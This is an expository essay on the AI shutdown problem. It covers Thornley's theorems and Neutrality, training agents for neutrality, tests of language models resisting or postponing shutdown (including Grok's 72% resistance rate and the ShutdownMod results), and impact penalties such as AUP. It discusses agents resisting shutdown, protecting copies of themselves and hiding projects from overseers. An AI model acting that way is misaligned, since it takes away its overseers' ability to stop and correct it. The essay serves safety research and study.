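Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can influence its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, people press it with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers this probability to f, and trying to cause one raises it to h. The attempts cost nothing and have no other effect. A press shuts the agent down at once. The theorem has six assumptions:

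1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and evaluates its actions by what it predicts will follow.
3. It is indifferent to the attempt to influence the button and cares only about the results.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it values equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

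Thornley proves that such an agent reliably tries to prevent a button press if it prefers staying on to shutting down, and to cause one if it prefers shutting down. Most of this follows from the sixth assumption, because preventing a press moves probability from "pressed" to "unpressed".

The theorem takes the agent's preference as given. For the tank robot, that preference depends on what the model contains after the press. Let f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, let running be worth 6 as before, and ignore the one-step delay before the press takes effect. The three actions are then worth:

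| After the press | Value of off | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null state | 0 | 5.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Rain continues | 5.26 | 5.93 | 5.63 | 5.34 |
| World freezes | 10 | 6.40 | 8.00 | 9.60 |

The robot prevents the press in the first two cases and causes it in the third.

Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to train an agent to have no preference about the button if its preferences are complete. With complete preferences, whenever the agent lacks a preference between two options, they are exactly tied, and any improvement to one breaks the tie. In his example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and at each length it prefers more facts to fewer. Each short trajectory can then tie with at most one long one, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

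A third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to act on such preferences. For instance, an agent that values the total number of facts it discovers would rather discover 5 facts now and 4 in the next step than discover 6 now and shut down. It would therefore give up one fact now to stay on for another step.

Thorstad objects that an agent's preferences may be conditional. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when he asks. This could explain why an agent obeys a request, but it doesn't by itself remove the agent's incentive to stop people from making the request.

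### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. Designers would train an agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but never between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST).

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Incomplete preferences are common. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The POST condition is stronger, because no improvement, however large, makes the agent prefer a long trajectory to a short one.

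Philosophers have objected that people can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Through a series of trades, it may end up paying for something it could have had for free, so it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

A more direct worry is that the agent would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that whatever a competent agent does in the wider world, it gives every possible length some probability above zero. It is therefore choosing between lotteries that contain the same lengths with different probabilities. He then relies on another principle, that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. He illustrates this with a prize wheel in an ice cream shop, where customers who don't mind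 which flavour they get won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

He calls the resulting condition Neutrality, and called a similar condition Timestep Dominance in earlier work. Applying it means comparing two lotteries separately at each length. If one lottery is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length, the agent chooses it. The probabilities of the lengths don't matter, as long as both lotteries include the same lengths.

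In Thornley's example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it:

| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because for either trajectory length it makes one more paperclip by doing so.

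Neutrality doesn't determine the choice when one option is better at one length and worse at another. For example, an investment might add nothing to a user's bank account in the first step and $3 in the second, while the alternative adds $1 in the first step and nothing in the second. The investment is worse if shutdown comes after the first step and better if it comes after the second. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which adds up the utility at each length without weighting it by the probability of that length. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the alternative 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown.

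The argument needs resisting shutdown to be worse for the agent than allowing it at some trajectory length, and no better at any other. Thornley discusses two exceptions. In one, the agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button, so blocking the button leaves it no worse off at any length. Thornley recommends providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

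In the other exception, the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it resists and survives, it expects to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting therefore gives 0 paperclips at the shorter length and 10 at the longer one, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance. If a paperclip counts the same at both lengths, Neutrality+ requires resistance, because the total across both lengths is 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown.

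Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. Surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a low-effort attempt that almost certainly fails. In his example, such an attempt raises the chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Surviving without resisting would also be good news for the agent, because it would suggest that people are willing to let it pursue its goals.

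### After the last step

In the 2024 paper, a trajectory such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ lists the agent's utility at each step and ends at "shutdown". For the third theorem, Thornley assumes that an agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown. If the tank floods after shutdown in one and stays dry in the other, the agent treats them as equal, unless the utilities before shutdown include the expected consequences. In this respect, shutdown in the model works like a null state.

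The 2025 definition is less restrictive. Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps, and an agent may prefer the one that results in more paperclips. The definition doesn't prevent the agent from counting paperclips that a factory makes after shutdown. The calculations below apply Thornley's conditions to an agent that counts these.

If resisting shutdown makes the tank robot 0.1 worse off and changes nothing else at a given trajectory length, then resisting is worse at every length, whether shutdown leads to a null state, a frozen world or continuing rain. A neutral robot therefore allows shutdown in all three cases, and the modeller can predict this without knowing the post-shutdown value.

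What happens after shutdown still affects how the robot prepares for it. Suppose the robot can build a second pump that keeps the tank dry forever. Building it deducts 1 from the robot's total once, and the reward function ignores the pump's work. The robot can then stand idle and receive a total of 10 − 1 = 9 whenever shutdown comes. Without the second pump, its total is between about 5.3 and 6, depending on the trajectory's length. Neutrality therefore requires the robot to build the pump. People may welcome this, but the calculation would be the same if the pump were a machine that nobody could stop.

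Thornley argues that if a neutral agent creates exact copies of itself, the copies are neutral too. To create a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original would probably have to train one, and would then face its own problem of getting that agent to do what it wants. He also expects people to find it easier to watch for such projects than for every possible form of resistance.

Each copy of a neutral agent is neutral about its own shutdown, but not about the shutdown of other copies. Suppose two copies make paperclips, and the first can give up one paperclip to keep the second running for an extra step, in which the second makes two. If this doesn't affect the length of the first copy's own trajectory, the total is one paperclip higher at every length, so Neutrality requires the first copy to protect the second. The second has the same reason to protect the first. People might then be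 unable to switch off either copy, although both satisfy Neutrality. A modeller could avoid this by letting a trajectory end only when the last copy has stopped, much as Carey and Everitt include subagents in their shutdown event.

Secrecy raises a similar difficulty. If people would stop any second pump they discovered, hiding it could increase the value of the world after shutdown at every trajectory length, even if hiding it had some disadvantage. Thornley's point about good news weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. An agent that builds openly and is still running later has learned that people tolerate the project. But shutdown straight after an open attempt suggests that people object, so secrecy can still be better at short lengths.

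The definition of length also assumes that a shut-down agent stays off. If a trajectory ends at the first shutdown, a later restart is an event in the world that the agent may have preferences about. In the earlier example, a chance of restarting before the rain raised the value of being off from 5.26 to 6.22, so a robot about to stop would give up as much as 0.96 in value for that chance. If the trajectory ends only at the final shutdown, any earlier pause is part of it, and the robot can prefer a trajectory of the same length without the pause.

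### Training for neutrality

An ordinary MDP has at least one optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, so rewards alone can't force an agent to choose trajectory lengths at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) therefore have the agent play many rounds in the same gridworld, a small board on which it moves from cell to cell, without remembering which lengths it chose before. Its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length.

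In a gridworld of this kind from a follow-up study, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. It can also press a button that delays shutdown by one move, and then reach a coin worth 4. A coin of value c in round i earns

r(c) = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds with the chosen length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the highest coin value available at the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Because of m, the best coin at either length earns the same reward before the first factor applies. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short trajectory ten times in a row gets a factor of 0.59 if it chooses it again and 1.69 if it presses the button. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2 and collect the best coin available. Thornley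 and colleagues prove that optimal policies for this reward function have both properties.

Their experiments used a simple learning algorithm that stores its policy in a table, and each agent learned to navigate a single gridworld. In the follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They then tested the networks on 200 gridworlds with unfamiliar layouts. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of gridworlds, each offering five courses of action.

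The results on unseen examples were:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of trajectory length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. A score of 0.75 in a single gridworld corresponds to a split of about 21 to 79, and 0.96 to about 38 to 62. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The PPO and A2C agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained simply to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random makes their agents less likely to overfit the training gridworlds.

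This measure does not count the value an agent gives up by being neutral. In the example gridworld, a perfectly neutral and useful agent collects coins worth 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent would have to prefer the longer trajectory to score highly on it. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce performance, and a loss of this kind could not show up in the usefulness score.

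In the gridworlds, "off" means that the agent has run out of moves and the round is over. The next round starts from the same layout, so nothing the agent built or damaged could carry over. In the language model experiment, the model only picks a course of action from a list. Neither experiment simulates or measures anything after shutdown.

They also don't test obedience. Nobody asks the agent to stop, and a perfectly neutral agent delays shutdown in half of all rounds. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a closer test, in which two language models can give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. Training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.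 The models had not trained on such choices, so this is some evidence of generalisation. But both still fell short of Neutrality, which requires an agent never to give anything up merely to change when it shuts down.

As Cullen and colleagues describe it, Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes changing the training environment so that an agent acts as if it could reject shutdown requests without penalty, but accepts them when they come. In the 2015 example, the agent could give up 1 of its 10 units to distract its programmers. If it acts as though it could ignore a button press without penalty, distracting them only lowers its total from 10 to 9, so it leaves them alone.

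Hudson's strict definition of corrigibility requires the agent to allow updates to any goal at any time. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges, however, that an agent may do serious damage before anyone can request an update, or prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. The definition concerns how the agent treats a request, so accepting one doesn't establish that the agent will stay off or that the world it leaves behind is safe.

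### What counts as off in tests of language models

In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), "off" meant that a script had deactivated the model before it finished its maths problems. Thorstad reports that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The measure therefore covers only the rest of the task, not whether a deactivated model would stay off or any consequences outside the list of problems.

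How often Grok 4 resisted shutdown depended heavily on the exact wording of the instructions. It resisted 72% of the time when simply told to comply, and still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interfered with the current task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected that the original instructions were unclear. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when the prompt explained that the models were being shut down so developers could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent trying to preserve itself would hardly comply more readily for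 that reason, so confusion about the task seems to explain these results better.

In *ShutdownMod*, a model can stop, postpone shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's signature. The experiment covers seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, six types of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two of the sources are sets of benchmark tasks, where the models respond to recorded histories and nobody executes their commands. The third consists of recorded conversations with software developers, which the experimenters resume in a real coding tool. In all three, choosing to stop counts as compliance, and what happens afterwards doesn't affect the score.

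Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The signature check made a large difference, as these figures for Terminal-Bench 2 show. The last column comes from a separate test in which the experimenters hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result, so stopping was the wrong response:

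| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped at a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

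A low rate of non-compliance is therefore not always a good sign. Without a way to verify requests, Gemini obeyed nearly all the real ones but also most of the false ones, while Qwen ignored every false request and almost half of the real ones. Doubts about who sent the request can't explain every failure, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had received confirmation that the signature was genuine.

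Some of the failures depend on how the test defines stopping. *ShutdownMod* classifies non-compliant responses by stated reason, and in 18.5% of those it classifies from developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing shutdown. On SWE-bench Verified, the model said the work was nearly finished in 14.4% of non-compliant responses. Kimi, for example, verified a request and then postponed shutdown because it had completed a repair but not submitted it. The test counts this as non-compliance, although a construction robot that secured its crane before shutting down would be doing much the same.

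## Measuring impact against a world that changes without the agent

An agent that obediently shuts down can still leave damage behind. One way to limit the damage, which Carey and Everitt mention, is to penalise the agent, while it runs, for changing the world more than its task requires. At each step the agent then receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a reference state called the baseline, d measures how far the real state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase on its shortest path but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette. To compute s′, the modeller has to specify how the world changes when the agent does nothing.

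### A world in which nobody turned the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take as their reference the world in which the AI never starts. To give this event a probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives. They describe each possible world by a vector V of very many unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

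R = max_v |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X)|,

and the AI maximises u − μR, where u is a bounded utility for its task and μ is a weight.

This penalty compares probabilities, not two particular histories. The weather is chaotic, so almost anything the AI does will change which storms occur, but its actions need not change the AI's predicted probability of those storms. Comparing two histories would count every altered storm as an impact.

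The reference world still contains people, who may react to the AI's absence. If the signal failed, the builders would probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem but leave it to other work. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, which removes differences that come from its mere existence. In the example of the tank owners who sold their hand pump when the robot arrived, this would help only if the owners didn't know whether the robot was on.

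### Frozen and moving baselines

Later work starts from a deployed agent that does nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume a "no-op" action that has the same effect as the agent being off for one step. The world then follows the exogenous law K during a no-op, as it does in the shutdown region. They compare these baselines:

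- Starting state: s′_t is always s₀, the state at deployment.
- Inaction: s′_t is the state after t steps of K from s₀.
- Stepwise inaction: s′_t is the state after one step of K from s_{t−1}, the state that the agent has really reached.

The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same in a world where nothing moves by itself. To tell them apart, Krakovna and colleagues use small gridworlds with a conveyor belt. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish to a person who eats it, and the agent's task is to reach a goal square elsewhere. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that breaks at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off.

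Their main deviation measure is relative reachability,

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(ρ(s′; x) − ρ(s; x), 0).

The reachability ρ(s; x) is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from s to x. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states, compared with the baseline. With discounting (γ = 0.99), the agents learned to behave as follows:

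| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the person | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized once the person has eaten the dish, because it can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. The penalty applies even though the agent didn't cause the loss, so it stops the person from eating. With the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the reference world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which is called offsetting. Offsetting disappears if the measure ignores whether states take longer to reach (γ = 1), because an agent that has saved the vase can still break it later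 and so hasn't lost access to any state.

A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed with all three baselines in another gridworld. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and every push is irreversible. Since the agent receives the maximum penalty whichever way it pushes, it takes the shortest path and wedges the box in a corner.

The tank shows how much the baseline matters when the change is random. (These figures are a calculation, not a published result.) Let d be the difference between the real and reference probabilities that the tank is dry, with a flood risk of 0.1 per unpumped step and γ = 0.9. The discounted penalties, before multiplying by β, are:

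| Baseline | Robot always pumps | Robot always stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 5.26 |
| Inaction | 5.26 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 0 |

Without a penalty, pumping is worth 0.74 more than standing idle. Under the inaction baseline, constant pumping becomes worse than idling once β exceeds 0.14, because the reference tank is almost certain to flood eventually and the robot is penalized more and more for keeping the real one dry. Under the stepwise baseline, this happens only once β exceeds 0.74. The starting-state baseline gives the robot another reason to pump, which suits the tank's owners, but in the Sushi environment the same mechanism deprives a person of a meal.

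### Effects that an agent should undo

The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. But directly comparing states misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which follow K forward from both the real state and the baseline and compare the outcomes.

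Rollouts solve only part of the problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In an inaction baseline that starts at deployment, the vase stays intact, so the agent is rewarded for closing the door.

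Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the door from the vase on the belt by the role each plays in the task. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which is a means to completing the task, but it should leave the vase intact, because the intact vase is a consequence of the task and often the reason for doing it. They suggest using a causal graph to protect whatever follows from the goal state, but they have no such rule for tasks that give rewards along the way instead of having a single goal.

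An alternative from the 2020 paper is to reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent has no incentive to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it would go on earning rewards after finishing. But the agent has this reason only if the rewards stop at shutdown, as they do when the model puts a null state after it. A saved vase remains saved while the robot is off, and if the reward function continues to count it in the shutdown region, the robot loses no reward by accepting shutdown.

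The 2020 paper also formally defines an interference incentive. It exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to 0, leaving only the auxiliary reward meant to discourage side effects. Krakovna and colleagues propose an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that a reference agent, which has done nothing so far, could also complete. If the agent needs n steps for a task and the reference agent needs n′, the task contributes min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). With this reward alone, no policy can earn more than doing nothing in a deterministic world. In Sushi, an agent without the reference took the dish in every episode, and one with it never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the reference and 0.05 with it.

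The proof covers only deterministic worlds, and the tank example suggests why randomness is difficult. Suppose the only possible future task needs a dry tank. The algorithm samples the rain separately for the real tank and the reference tank. If the robot does nothing for one step, both are dry with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it pumps, both are dry with probability 0.9. Pumping therefore earns more than the baseline policy even though the model of the rain is correct. If the same rain fell on both tanks, the probability would be 0.9 in either case and the incentive to pump would disappear.

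Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car will probably crash if its driver program does nothing on a motorway. With a stepwise baseline, the crash is the default at every moment, so the agent isn't penalised for lesser damage, such as spilt coffee, that the crash would have caused anyway. The 2020 paper replies that a baseline should represent what happens by default, not what is safe, because its purpose is to filter out harm that the agent didn't cause. That is reasonable for rain, which the agent doesn't cause, but less so for the crash, because the agent itself brought the car up to speed.

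### Attainable utility and the off switch

Relative reachability counts states, and most of them may not matter to anyone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_n. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best discounted total of R_i that the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the no-op. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the task reward R with

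R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The denominator keeps the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive. These rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. Breaking equipment, for instance, affects the agent's ability to do many things, so it changes many Q_i. The experiments use 30 randomly generated reward functions, and in one gridworld five were enough to prevent side effects.

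The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. This is deliberate, because if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent can achieve more after disabling its off switch than after doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would be zero for disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues test this in a gridworld where the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off switch. It can't reach its goal in two steps, so the best result is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Other gridworlds contain the vase on its belt and a pallet moving towards a person, which the agent should not stop. The table lists whether each variant behaved well:

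| Variant | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP that penalises only decreases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes |

The agent without rollouts disables the switch because Q_i(s, ∅) includes only one step of inaction. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the agent is on, the best policy after that step is to disable the switch immediately. The penalty for disabling it one step earlier is therefore at most 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996.

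The successful result also depends on what "off" means. Turner and colleagues attribute it to the agent being unable to pursue any objective once it is off. In the gridworld, shutdown ends the episode and all later auxiliary rewards are 0, as in a null state. Suppose instead that an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step on which the tank is dry, with no penalty for pumping. A running robot can obtain 10, so disabling the switch changes the attainable utility by 10 if being off is a null state, by 4.74 if the rain continues and by 0 if the world freezes. A more realistic model of the world after shutdown therefore weakens the deterrent against disabling the switch, and a model in which the world freezes can remove it.

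Krakovna and colleagues found a similar dependence. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised for both increases and decreases in reachability or attainable utility left the off switch working, while agents penalised only for decreases disabled it. Penalising increases did not have this advantage in a gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Their agents with a starting-state baseline also left the switch working, whereas the corresponding AUP agent disabled it, so the effect of a baseline depends on the rest of the design.

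Even a good baseline does not determine λ, the weight of the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if a designer lowers this weight gradually, the agent may do nothing for a long time and then go straight to something dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates, using a statistical method that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method still measures impact relative to a chosen baseline action, so the modeller has to know that action's consequences.

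### A no-op that stops the world

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends AUP to an agent that has only a belief b about the state. Its no-op satisfies

f(S, a_∅, ∅) = S,

so the reference world stands still for the whole round. The agent can't choose this no-op, which serves only as a reference in the calculation. The utility for preserving the switch is

U₂ = −|E_b[w] − E_b′[w]|,

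where w is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and b′ is the agent's prediction after the round.

Suppose the switch fails by itself with probability 0.05 per step, and the model correctly identifies a broken switch. If the agent only waits, predicted access falls from 1 to 0.95, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.05 for doing nothing. If the reference followed K, access would also fall to 0.95 in the reference, and the penalty would be 0. In this example, the step in Nayebi's one-round proof that sets U₂ to 0 is valid only if the reference follows K.

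The moving reference creates a different problem. Suppose people will approve either servicing the switch, so that it can't fail in this round, or repairing it after it has failed. The charges per round are:

| Reference | Let a working switch age | Service it | Leave a broken switch | Repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, with a working switch | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current state, as in Nayebi's penalty | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
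| One step of K from the current state | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

Nayebi's reference rewards preventing damage to the switch but penalises repairing it, because it measures change from the current state, in which the switch is already broken. Only a reference fixed at the starting state rewards both. The stepwise reference penalises the agent even for servicing the switch, since the absolute value counts improved access as an impact.

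An inaction baseline that runs from the start would be worse. After 14 rounds, the reference switch works with probability 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. An agent that had kept its switch in perfect order would incur a penalty of 0.51 in that round, but only 0.49 if the switch were broken, so from then on it could lower its penalty by breaking the switch.

These charges are small, but the weights magnify them. With the earlier example's weights of 6 on U₂ and 1 on the task, a charge of 0.05 on U₂ lowers the agent's weighted total by 0.3. The agent therefore prefers proposing to service the switch over proposing a task unless the task is worth at least 0.3 more, which people would probably welcome.

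The same incentive would be less welcome in U₄, the general impact penalty, which uses the same frozen reference for a whole list of auxiliary utilities. Suppose one of ten such utilities records whether a dish of food is still on the table. When a person eats the food, U₄ falls to −0.1, even though the agent only waited. The agent can avoid this by getting permission to take the food away, much like the agent in Sushi. The theorems count any impact penalty as a failure, so even an agent with no errors, for which the bound on failure is 0, would fail whenever someone ate the food.

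In the many-round game, the no-op is an action with its own transition probabilities, so the world may change while the agent does nothing. The rule against interfering with the switch compares the expected loss of human control after each move with the expected loss after a no-op. Suppose an operator's retirement would reduce people's control by 0.02. An agent that stands by satisfies the rule as long as the no-op's transitions include the retirement. If the no-op froze the world, as in the one-round penalty, standing by would violate the rule, and the agent would have to prevent the retirement or make up for the lost control.

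A designer could combine the two kinds of reference, although neither version of Nayebi's paper does so. U₂ would penalise only decreases in access compared with a working switch at the start, and U₄ would compare everything else with what happens under K. The agent would then maintain and repair its switch but leave the person's lunch alone. But the designer would have to list in advance the natural changes the agent should resist, and impact penalties were meant to make such lists unnecessary.
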